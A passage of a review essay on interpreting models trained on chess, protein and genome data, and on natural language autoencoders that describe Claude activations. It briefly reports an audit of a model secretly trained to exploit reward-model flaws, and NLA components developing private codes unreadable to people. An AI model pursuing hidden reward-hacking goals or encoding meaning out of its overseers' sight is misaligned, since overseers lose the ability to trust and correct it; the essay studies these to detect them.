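Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues call the gain statistically significant and give a standard error of 0.12, which is too small to fit these counts. Even if the gains and losses were as uniform as the totals allow, the standard error across concepts would be about 0.32, giving a p-value of about 0.02. A test that compares only the number of improvements and declines gives a p-value of 0.11. Improvement is more likely than not, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error suggests. The researchers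 present the study as a proof of concept because of its small sample.

The study also had no control group, so any improvement might have come from players learning to look for strange quiet moves and long-term sacrifices in general after seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they argue that top players already search for such moves. Their experiment with student networks is a reason to take the possibility seriously, because lessons on one concept also improved play in random positions. A good control would have players study one concept and then solve puzzles for another.

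It would also help to compare the puzzles with ordinary study of AlphaZero's games, since players can learn from a program without anyone extracting its concepts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Go players studied the corner openings of AlphaGo Zero, another self-taught program. Some of these openings are now standard in top competitions.

Another limitation is that the study counts a move as correct if it matches AlphaZero's. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and examined its reply in a common opening. Two runs gave one move a probability of at least 85%, and the other two gave a different move at least 88%, although many experts consider the moves equally good. Some of AlphaZero's preferences therefore vary by chance between training runs. Finding the same concepts in a second run would make it more likely that the grandmasters were learning about chess rather than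 about the preferences of one trained network.

### New combinations and understanding

Schut and colleagues count new connections between familiar ideas as new knowledge, so the bishop detour and queen sacrifice could qualify. As the researchers say, provoking a weakness, giving up material and improving a piece's position are all familiar, and only their combination seemed new. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) calls the study's concepts "alien, but learnable". "Unfamiliar" would be more cautious, since players had names for most of the parts.

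The study doesn't show how much of what AlphaZero represents is beyond people's ability to learn, because the researchers discarded candidate concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero couldn't learn. Some of these may have been too difficult, while others were probably noise.

A broad-to-fine description also works poorly here. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". In its example, AlphaZero abandons an obvious attack on the king and moves its queen toward the other side. The description gives a broad category but doesn't identify which of the many such maneuvers belong to the concept. For the concept behind the bishop detour and the queen sacrifice, the researchers found connections between its vector and those for the known concepts of gaining space and recapturing pieces. These connections suggest a general subject,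 but the researchers admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

Solving more puzzles is weak evidence that a player has understood the concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing whether people can predict a machine's concept in a new position. In chess, researchers could mix positions from two concepts and ask a grandmaster to sort them. A player who found the right moves but couldn't sort the positions might have become better at chess without learning the difference between the concepts. A player could also sort the positions correctly but miss the right moves, because recognizing a plan doesn't guarantee calculating it correctly.

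### Features of Leela Chess Zero

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied sparse dictionaries to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's self-play method. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but rebuild a component's output from its input, and a similar method for attention, the part of the network that moves information between squares. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each unit responded. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and neurons 2.05, so Cammarata's favorable view of neurons doesn't seem to apply to this network.

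The rules of chess let a computer check a description of a feature. The researchers chose some features and wrote a rule describing each. They then measured how often a feature's firings fit its rule, and how often the feature fired where the rule applied.

| Rule | Firings that fit the rule | Matching squares on which the feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| A piece that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
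| Where the opponent's queen threatens checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Squares of the same color as the player's king | 100% | 8.6% |
| The starting square of the network's likeliest move | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The last feature fires on fewer than one in 50 of the squares that its rule covers. Calling it a feature for starting squares is like labeling a golden-retriever feature "dog". The broad category is mostly right, but the label omits whatever else determines when the feature fires. Lin and colleagues attribute such gaps to feature splitting. To confirm this, they would need to find the features that cover the remaining squares and say what distinguishes them.

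An unusual move by the network needn't reflect a deeper concept. In one position, White can deliver checkmate immediately, but without search the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for another move. Researchers traced the error partly to features that overestimated the need for a defensive pawn.

### Concepts that fade in later layers

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report a result that seems closer to Olah's prediction. They trained probes for six human concepts, such as control of the center, on a chess network with 270 million parameters. Probe accuracy was up to 85% in early layers but usually only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the network's representations become more alien as they become more useful for choosing moves.

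This network learned from another engine's evaluations rather than from self-play, so it doesn't directly test what a network learns without human games. The fall in accuracy also doesn't show that new concepts replaced the old ones, because later layers may discard information about the center after using it to compare moves.

The probes may also have had too little data, since their examples were drawn from only 1,500 positions. The most flexible probe, which combined activations from the whole position, reached 62% for well-placed knights, while a simpler one reached 84%. A probe with access to more information should do better if it has enough examples.

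When the researchers tested the simpler probe on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces, its accuracy for the knights fell to 72%. They take this as evidence that the network memorized typical positions. But the probe had learned only from ordinary positions, so it could have relied on typical arrangements even if the network's concept was more general.

### Explanations without looking inside the network

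*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) uses language models to explain why an engine prefers one move to another, without examining the engine's activations. Each explanation is a short program that returns true or false for any position, for example by checking whether a player is ahead in material. It should return true for positions that follow the better move and keep its advantage. It should return false for positions that follow a weaker move, and for those where the player made the better move but later wasted the advantage. This last group makes the test harder because it resembles the positions that should return true, much as images of other dogs make a harder test for the label "golden retriever".

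The score is the lowest accuracy across the three groups. When asked directly, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1%, largely because it relied on details such as the exact squares of the two queens. Press and Golubev then had the model propose general ideas and kept those that were more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. Choosing the most relevant of these ideas for each move raised the score to 29.6%, the highest among the eight models tested. In Go, the same method raised Fable 5's score from 15.9% to 31.4%.

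These are large improvements, but a program answering at random would average about 35%. Its mistakes would be spread across the three groups, whereas a real explanation often gives the same answer for similar positions and fails completely on one group. Comparisons by 15 titled chess players gave the new method mild support at best. They preferred its explanations in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.5% to 70.9%.

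Knowing which human concepts a network represents didn't help much either. An earlier method that guides written commentary with probes for 21 named concepts in Leela Chess Zero scored 5.1% on the same chess test. The engine's reasons may involve concepts missing from such lists, but a familiar concept can also be too broad to explain a move. For example, "White has a centralized knight" may be true after both the better move and the worse one.

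## Features of models trained on genomes and proteins

Like AlphaZero, a model trained on proteins or DNA learns mostly from data that people didn't write. Evolution produced the sequences, so the model's representations mostly don't originate in anything people can readily understand. But biologists have spent decades building databases of what particular stretches of these sequences do, and researchers can compare a model's features against these databases.

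These databases describe proteins much better at the broad level than at the fine one. An annotation may cover a region several hundred amino acids long, while a feature activates on only two of those amino acids. Short functional patterns also have far fewer entries. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, one of the main databases of such patterns listed only about 350 in 2025.

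### Matching protein features to a database

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on a small version of one such model, ESM-2. This version has six layers and represents each amino acid by 320 activations per layer. Each SAE had 10,240 features.

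They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that experts review. These included binding sites, short motifs and domains, which are stretches of a protein that fold or work as a unit. For each feature and concept, they calculated

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{firings inside the annotation}}{\text{all firings}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{annotated domains with at least one firing}}{\text{all annotated domains}}$$

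and combined the two as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

(Here the feature predicts the label. When a description predicts a feature's firings, precision and recall swap roles.)

Counting domains instead of amino acids in the recall can raise a feature's F1 score a lot. One feature fires on two positions in each tyrosine recombinase, a kind of enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA. It covers only 1.1% of the amino acids in tyrosine recombinase domains, so its ordinary F1 score would be about 0.02, but its adjusted score is 1.

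The adjustment keeps narrow features from failing just because they are narrow, but it also lets overly broad labels score well. The label "tyrosine recombinase domain" gets a perfect score even though it doesn't specify which two positions the feature responds to, much as "dog" can score well for a feature that fires only on golden retrievers. This mismatch seems to be typical. In a newer protein model, *RumiFold* (2026) found that most of the features it could label detect a family or domain but fire on only a few amino acids in each member.

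Simon and Zou counted a feature or neuron as matching a concept if the F1 score was above 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. The best layer had 2,548 matching features, while no layer had more than 46 matching neurons. The features covered up to 143 concepts and the neurons 15.

The first comparison exaggerates the difference, because each dictionary has 32 times as many features as the layer has activations. As shares, the counts are about 25% of the features and 14% of the neurons. The number of concepts is better evidence for the SAEs. But the "neurons" in this comparison are entries in the residual stream, where the outputs of many units overlap. The result therefore doesn't contradict Cammarata's favorable view of neurons inside MLP layers, which this study didn't examine.

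As a control, the researchers shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model. None of the resulting features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so the matches depend on what ESM-2 learned. However, hundreds of features each still responded to a single kind of amino acid. An SAE can find these from the input alone, so a feature for glycine, for example, isn't evidence that the model learned anything about proteins.

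### From "kinase" to the catalytic loop

Kinases are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. Simon and Zou found three features with similar directions that all fire in the binding site of protein kinases. The database supplies the broad description, first "protein kinase" and then "binding site". For a finer description, the researchers looked at where each feature fired in the protein's structure. One fired on a helix and a strand just before the catalytic loop, the part that carries out the reaction. The other two fired on different regions near the loop.

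Each of the three features fired strongly on the others' best examples. The description "protein kinase" would therefore score highly for all three if a judge had to predict only which proteins activate a feature. Testing the finer description would require the judge to predict which positions within a single kinase activate the feature.

In another group, three features matched the database label "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel", which was too narrow for two of them. A beta barrel is a sheet of protein strands rolled into a cylinder, and these receptors, found in the outer membranes of bacteria, are one type. The first feature responded specifically to this type and had an F1 score of 0.998. The other two scored 0.793 and 0.611 because they also fired on other beta barrels. If their recall was perfect, about 34% and 56% of their firings were outside the labelled type. These two resemble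 broader parents of the first feature, but all three passed the matching test under the same narrow label.

Simon and Zou tested one fine distinction by changing the model's activations, as well as matching features to a database. Collagen, a structural protein, has a glycine at every third position. Three features fired on glycines in this pattern, while others fired on glycines in general. The researchers gave ESM-2 a short sequence with one visible glycine and a hidden amino acid three places later, then strengthened each feature at the visible glycine only. Strengthening the pattern features made the model more likely to predict glycine at the hidden position as well, while strengthening the general features affected only the visible position. This is better evidence than a database match, because the narrower description predicted an effect that "glycine" alone would not.

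### Descriptions for features without annotations

Across all layers, fewer than 20% of features matched a Swiss-Prot concept. To describe more of them, Simon and Zou showed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 40 proteins for each of 1,200 features, along with the proteins' database entries and the positions where the feature fired. Claude wrote a description of each feature, then used it to predict how strongly the feature would fire on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72.

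These descriptions worked about equally well whether or not a feature closely matched Swiss-Prot (the correlation between the two scores was 0.11). One feature with no matching annotation responded to a spiral of strands built from repeats of six amino acids, which occurs in proteins with various functions.

But the test is easier than it sounds. Claude predicted only the strongest activation anywhere in a protein, and it was given the protein's database entry. A description that named only the right protein family could often succeed by matching names, even if it left out the few positions that mattered. Simon and Zou also excluded features with too few strong examples, which are probably among the hardest to describe.

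In the more recent *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), agents based on GPT-5 had written descriptions for all 16,384 features of a larger protein model. Of these features, 16,113 fall into eleven familiar categories, including binding sites, domains and structural motifs. Nearly all the features may fit known kinds of biology. But a language model that has to describe a feature will usually find some familiar category for it, so having a description for every feature is not evidence that the annotation problem is solved.

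### Coding regions and viral DNA in Evo 2

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, learned to predict the next nucleotide (DNA letter) in genomes from all domains of life. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes SAE features from layer 26 of the 32-layer version. Some activate on coding sequences, the parts of DNA that encode proteins. Others activate on the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of a gene, on genes for the RNA molecules that help build proteins, or on DNA that came from viruses.

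Some Evo 2 features correspond to the shape of the protein that the DNA encodes. In one stretch of the *E. coli* genome, features for helices and sheets matched the structure that AlphaFold 3, a separate model, predicted for the protein. DNA has no explicit labels for these shapes, so Evo 2 must have learned sequence patterns that go with them.

Goodfire checked many of these features with Simon and Zou's domain-adjusted F1 score. An outside group, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), later tested one much more thoroughly in *LAMBDA*. This feature, number 19746, is supposed to detect prophages, which are viral genomes that have become part of a bacterium's DNA. The group ran it on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It fired cleanly on the prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or fired mainly on something else.

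They scored each method with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. The feature averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations and about 0.79 for the best conventional tool. That is impressive for a single feature from an SAE trained without prophage labels. But someone who had seen only the clean genomes would have overestimated how well "prophage" describes the feature.

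Lindsey and colleagues also reviewed 305 regions without a viral annotation that at least two DNA models had flagged as viral. The flags came from classifiers rather than from the SAE feature, but they are an example of model predictions that go beyond a database's annotations.

| Result of the manual review | Regions |
|---|---|
| Likely virus | 22 |
| Possible virus | 92 |
| Weak viral signal | 113 |
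| Other mobile DNA | 47 |
| Unlikely to be viral | 31 |

The 22 likely viruses suggest that the database is incomplete, so some apparent mistakes are correct. The researchers conclude that most of the flagged regions are mobile DNA, which can move between genomes. Their review only partly supports this, since it placed just 47 regions in other classes of mobile DNA and left most of the rest uncertain. If they are right, "mobile DNA" would be a better broad label than "virus" for much of what these models detect.

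### The tree of life as a curved surface

Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* found that species lie along a curved surface in the space of activations, and that distances along the surface reflect how closely related they are. This differs from the arrangement an SAE might have, with one feature for each group in biologists' hierarchy of classes, orders, families and so on. That existing hierarchy should make evolutionary relatedness an ideal case for broad-to-fine explanation.

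The study covered more than 2,400 species of bacteria. Two species with nearly identical genes would give similar activations even if the model represented nothing about evolution. To avoid this, the researchers sampled random 4,000-nucleotide stretches from each genome independently, covering about 5% of it. They recorded the activations in layer 24 over the second half of each stretch and averaged them into one list of numbers per species.

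The true distance between each pair of species was measured as the total length of the branches connecting them in a published evolutionary tree. These lengths reflect mutations in 120 genes that most bacteria share.

The researchers then linked each species to the 27 others whose representations were closest in angle. The distance between two species along the surface is the length of the shortest path through these links. For example, if A and C are each linked to B at 20 degrees but not to each other, the distance from A to C is 40 degrees. The angle measured directly between A and C might be only 30 degrees, because the surface bends.

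These path lengths rose roughly in line with evolutionary distance. The main exceptions were pairs that included Mycoplasmatales, an order of bacteria with no cell walls and very small genomes.

Goodfire also looked for a flatter version of the same map. If $x$ is the representation of a species and $b$ a learned constant, a table of weights $W$ reduces it to 10 numbers, $z = W(x - b)$. Training adjusts $W$ so that the angle between two species predicts their evolutionary distance $d$:

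$$\hat{d}_{12} = \beta \arccos\!\left(\frac{z_1 \cdot z_2}{\lVert z_1 \rVert\,\lVert z_2 \rVert}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is a learned scale. A second term in the loss rewards reconstructing $x$ from $z$. The predicted distances correlated with the true ones at 0.98, and the 10 dimensions captured about 70% of the variation between species.

The correlation of 0.98 isn't strong evidence by itself. Each representation has 4,096 numbers and there are fewer species than that, so a table of weights could in principle place every training species at any position. The correlation was still about 0.9 when the researchers withheld whole branches of the tree, which is stronger evidence.

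*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) reports a small replication that had less success. It covered 2,458 species and took four and a half days.

| Distance between representations | Correlation in Goodfire's study | Correlation in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Straight angle (rank correlation) | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Shortest path along the surface | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Angle after reduction to 10 dimensions | 0.98 | 0.50 |

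The replication used species from only three files of Evo 2's training data, so it may have covered the tree unevenly. It found the same general pattern, but the large difference makes the strength of the result uncertain.

It is also unclear how much Evo 2 represents ancestry itself. Related bacteria tend to use similar proportions of the four nucleotides and similar short combinations of them. Goodfire could predict a species' position in the 10-dimensional space from the frequencies of combinations of up to four nucleotides, with a correlation of about 0.9. Evo 2 may therefore represent these frequencies rather than ancestry. A useful control would be to predict evolutionary distance directly from the frequencies, without the model.

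The tree may not come entirely from DNA either. According to *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2*, one of the datasets used to train Evo 2 has the names of taxonomic groups inserted into the sequences at regular intervals. The model could have learned to associate these names with particular styles of DNA, in which case this representation would come partly from human-readable labels.

A benchmark of individual sequences gives another reason for caution. In *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*, Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025) built trees from the distances between models' representations and measured how far their branching differed from published trees, where 0 means no difference. On one collection of trees, Evo 2 scored 0.84, which was worse than counting the positions where two sequences differ (0.75) or using a standard tree-building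 method (0.65). All the protein language models they compared also did worse than counting differences on this collection.

The two studies addressed different questions. Goodfire averaged over many parts of a genome and trained a transformation to recover the evolutionary tree, while Ektefaie and colleagues used single sequences and measured distances without a trained transformation. Evo 2 can contain broad information about relatedness even if exact branches are hard to reconstruct from its untransformed representations.

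A broad-to-fine label can't fully describe the curved surface. The class name "Bacilli" identifies one region but not which other classes lie nearby, just as the name "Monday" doesn't indicate that Sunday comes before it. Goodfire argues that SAEs capture such surfaces poorly, but groups may still have separate features. The study suggests that each branch may have its own additional direction, which would help explain the weaker results on withheld branches.

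### Features that led to new findings

Some features have helped identify missing annotations in protein databases. One feature that Simon and Zou studied activates on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif that binds metal ions. Swiss-Prot listed this motif in every protein that strongly activated the feature except one, and another database, InterPro, listed a Nudix motif in that protein. A second feature similarly led to a protein with a missing domain label. Other databases already had the information in both cases, so the findings are confirmed only as omissions in Swiss-Prot.

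A third feature suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. No database listed these sites for most of the proteins, and Simon and Zou say the suggestion still needs testing. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* also found features that activate on amino acids known to make small antibodies more stable in heat, and on others that nobody had linked to stability. These others are candidates for experiments. People still had to interpret the features by hand.

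The best-known possible discovery concerns Alzheimer's disease. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained its model Pleiades on human DNA, including such fragments, and on methyl groups, which are chemical marks that cells attach to DNA. A classifier built on Pleiades could distinguish people with Alzheimer's from people without it. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* traced most of the classifier's performance to nine SAE features, all strongly correlated with fragment length.

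This was surprising because earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, not fragment length. To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome. They selected 11 of the resulting 2,478 numbers using data from 81 people and trained a simple classifier on them. They tested it on 25 people from another study. The table shows the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, where 50% is chance.

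| Information used | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 78% | 56–95% |
| Methylation | 55% | 29–79% |
| Types of cell that released the DNA | 54% | 31–78% |
| All three | 84% | 66–97% |

Fragment length probably carries some information about who had the disease in this small group. The intervals overlap too much to establish that fragment length works better than methylation. The same combined classifier was no better than chance for Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it doesn't just detect general damage to the nervous system.

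Goodfire warns that the signal might come from how the samples were collected rather than from the disease. The second group of people came from a separate study, which makes an error specific to the first group less likely but doesn't rule out a cause common to both. The hypothesis is promising but unconfirmed, and tests in larger groups are under way.

The explanation was also possible only because fragment length is a familiar quantity that researchers can measure. The finer part of the explanation is less certain. Many of the selected measures concern fragments shorter than 147 nucleotide pairs, the length that wraps around the core of the protein spool on which cells store DNA. Goodfire also argues that Pleiades represents lengths of 147 and 167 in a special way, citing how its curve of fragment lengths bends there. But the article calls the bend at 167 a minimum in one passage and a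 peak in another, so this evidence is hard to interpret.

### How choosing familiar features distorts the picture

Researchers often select for known biology before interpreting individual features. For each layer, Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs and kept the one whose best features matched Swiss-Prot most closely. Goodfire concentrated on layer 26 of Evo 2 because its features initially looked the most biologically interesting. The public viewer for these features, Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, displays those that match known concepts and ranks them by accuracy. These choices are sensible for finding useful features, but together they likely make the published examples more familiar than the model's features as a whole.

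In *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, Kendiukhov (2026) measured this bias in two models trained on gene activity in individual cells. He switched off one SAE feature at a time, recorded which later features changed, and counted how often each changed feature shared a term in biological databases with the one he had switched off. When he started from features chosen for their annotations, 51–69% of the connections had a shared term, compared with 22–26% when he started from 20 features chosen at random.

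The lower figures were still 2.5 to 3.1 times those expected by chance, so the models' connections reflect known biology. But selection made the agreement look roughly two to three times as common as it was. Some of the drop may come from gaps in the databases. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found at least one matching annotation for only 52.4% of 82,525 features in one of these models, and a feature with no annotation can't share a term with another feature.

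A method can also be limited to known biology. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* trains probes to read known annotations from Evo 2, then measures how a change in a person's DNA alters the probes' predictions. A language model explains the results in ordinary sentences. Another language model rated these explanations 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without Evo 2.

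That test used 154 variants whose effects experts had already reviewed carefully. About two million variants in the collection have unknown effects, and some may act through mechanisms that have no name. As Goodfire acknowledges, the probes can't detect such mechanisms, so the language model could only explain those variants in terms of the biology it was given.

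## Activations described in sentences and in newly coined words

A method that describes activations in free text doesn't need a list of known properties, as Goodfire's probes for genetic variants did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced one such method, developed at Anthropic. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) rebuilds an activation from an intermediate form, but that form is a few short passages of English instead of a list of feature strengths. Each text describes everything in one activation, whereas each of Goodfire's neuron descriptions covered one neuron across many inputs.

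### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The researchers choose a layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and record its activation at one token. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a prompt to describe a list of numbers, with the activation inserted in place of one token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token at the model's input). It then writes four or five short passages. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the chosen one. It estimates the activation from the passages, without the original text.

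Untrained copies write nonsense, because they have never received an activation from a later layer as input. The researchers therefore showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained both copies on its answers, then trained them together to reduce the reconstruction error

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert_2^2$$

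where $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ is the text and $\hat{h}(z)$ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with a smaller error more likely. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style it started with, but nothing in the error itself rewards a description for being readable or true.

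The researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with that of always guessing the average activation, $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

Suppose there are four equally common activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), which is a squared distance of 1 from each of them. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6) for (1, 0), its squared error is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4. If its squared error is also 0.4 on each of the other three, the FVE is 0.6.

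Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, use four such points to show that this training can fail to reward a description that is true but broad. The one-word description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four activations, but the remaining two average to (0, 0), so the best guess is the same as before and the FVE stays at 0.

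### Results for three Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The initial training on summaries typically gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. On five tests of whether a grader could recover known information from the descriptions, scores also rose during training, though some gains were small, such as the Opus score's rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test. Opus had the lowest FVE of the three models but the best results on four of the five tests, so FVE is a poor way to compare NLAs for different models.

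The researchers point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some common tests of related methods, a model given only the text matched or beat the methods that read activations.

Other results are harder to explain as the NLA restating the text. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt's only obvious cue, the word "vodka", and well before the model replied in Russian. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found foreign-language prompts that had been translated into English while their replies had not.

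They also had AI agents investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause of its behavior without access to the training data, while agents with an SAE did not do so reliably. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it may have supplied some of this knowledge. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know what one activation contains, though it may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned.

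### Accurate themes and invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model was reading. For one passage about Korean historical records, the description named a source that the passage never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which claims about a text's theme were true 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about people, places and other named things, and 24% for details such as quotations. The broad claims in a description are therefore much more reliable than the fine ones, but the two are hard to tell apart by their wording because invented names are stated as confidently as correct themes. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens are somewhat more likely to be true.

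Lek and colleagues tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One judge model answered classification questions using only the descriptions, and another checked each claim against the original text.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
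| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

The last column somewhat overstates how many claims are invented, because a correct claim about what the model plans to write next would also lack support in the text. But many claims are plainly invented. For example, one text gives the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description instead gives Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The last two surnames are spelled somewhat like the real one, which may be why they helped the reconstructor.

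Training doesn't seem to solve the problem of false claims. Their rate stayed roughly flat for the Claude models. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the share of true claims for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

Lek and colleagues then changed the reward. Their reconstructor models the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of making a single guess, so "horizontal" would now earn some reward. For Gemma-3-12B, this reduced the share of unsupported claims from 77.8% to 60.8%, with little change in how useful the descriptions were.

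### What happens when the words change

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a code based on exact wording, which rewriting the descriptions should destroy. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and each change lowered the FVE only slightly. Deleting true claims lowered the FVE more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text lowered it more than deleting unrelated false claims, though both differences were noisy.

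In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced 1,517 specific claims in the Qwen NLA's descriptions with false alternatives, one at a time. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The true figure is probably higher, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the reconstruction remained good after paraphrasing and failed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend much more on the general subject than on individual facts.

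Editing a description can also change what the original model does. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions of the description through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house".

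This edit might have worked just by promoting the word "mouse". In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed the description to say that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded, the model gave odd numbers more often. This edit didn't name a particular answer, so it's better evidence that the description captured something the model used. But the behavior was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

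### Do the words mean the same thing to the model?

Good reconstruction shows that a text identifies an activation, but not that it explains the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the example of a model that names the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas. If the reconstructor recovered only "Texas" from each, the two descriptions would score equally well, though only the first indicates how the model arrived at Texas. Šekrst and Geld accept that the editing experiments connect words to the model's behavior, but argue that the experiments don't establish, for instance, that an activation is a belief about rewards rather than a tendency to give certain answers.

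The most worrying evidence comes from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which initially trained a Qwen NLA on false statements that Claude wrote about each text. After reinforcement learning, only 0.7% of this NLA's claims were true, yet it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA that started from Claude's normal summaries.

Part of the explanation is that Claude usually quoted the text's last word correctly even when asked to be wrong about everything else. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the last token, reached 0.67. The false claims may also have corresponded to the true ones in a consistent way. If the verbalizer always wrote "Portugal" for texts about Peru, the reconstructor could learn that "Portugal" means Peru. Translating the description into French would not expose this, because the French text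 would still mention Portugal.

Dingeto found private codes of this kind in an experiment with artificial texts whose facts were all known. They appeared in all five runs of standard training, as false wording that the reconstruction depended on. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of this wording that mattered fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still mattered. Switching reconstructors is a better test of shared meaning than paraphrasing, and it would be worth trying on the Claude NLAs.

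One can also check a description's predictions against the model's behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) turns explanations into claims that a particular edit to a prompt will change how often the model does something. A claim counts as true if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moves by no more than 15. A description that only identifies an activation would have no special advantage on this test.

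### Learning a new word from examples

Using a familiar word in a different sense in effect creates a new term. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words openly, on the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently and familiar labels can therefore mislead. For example, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Calling its concept "sentiment" encourages people to assume that it matches their own, whereas a new word would remind them to look for differences. The new word would need to be broad enough to use often and narrow enough to be informative.

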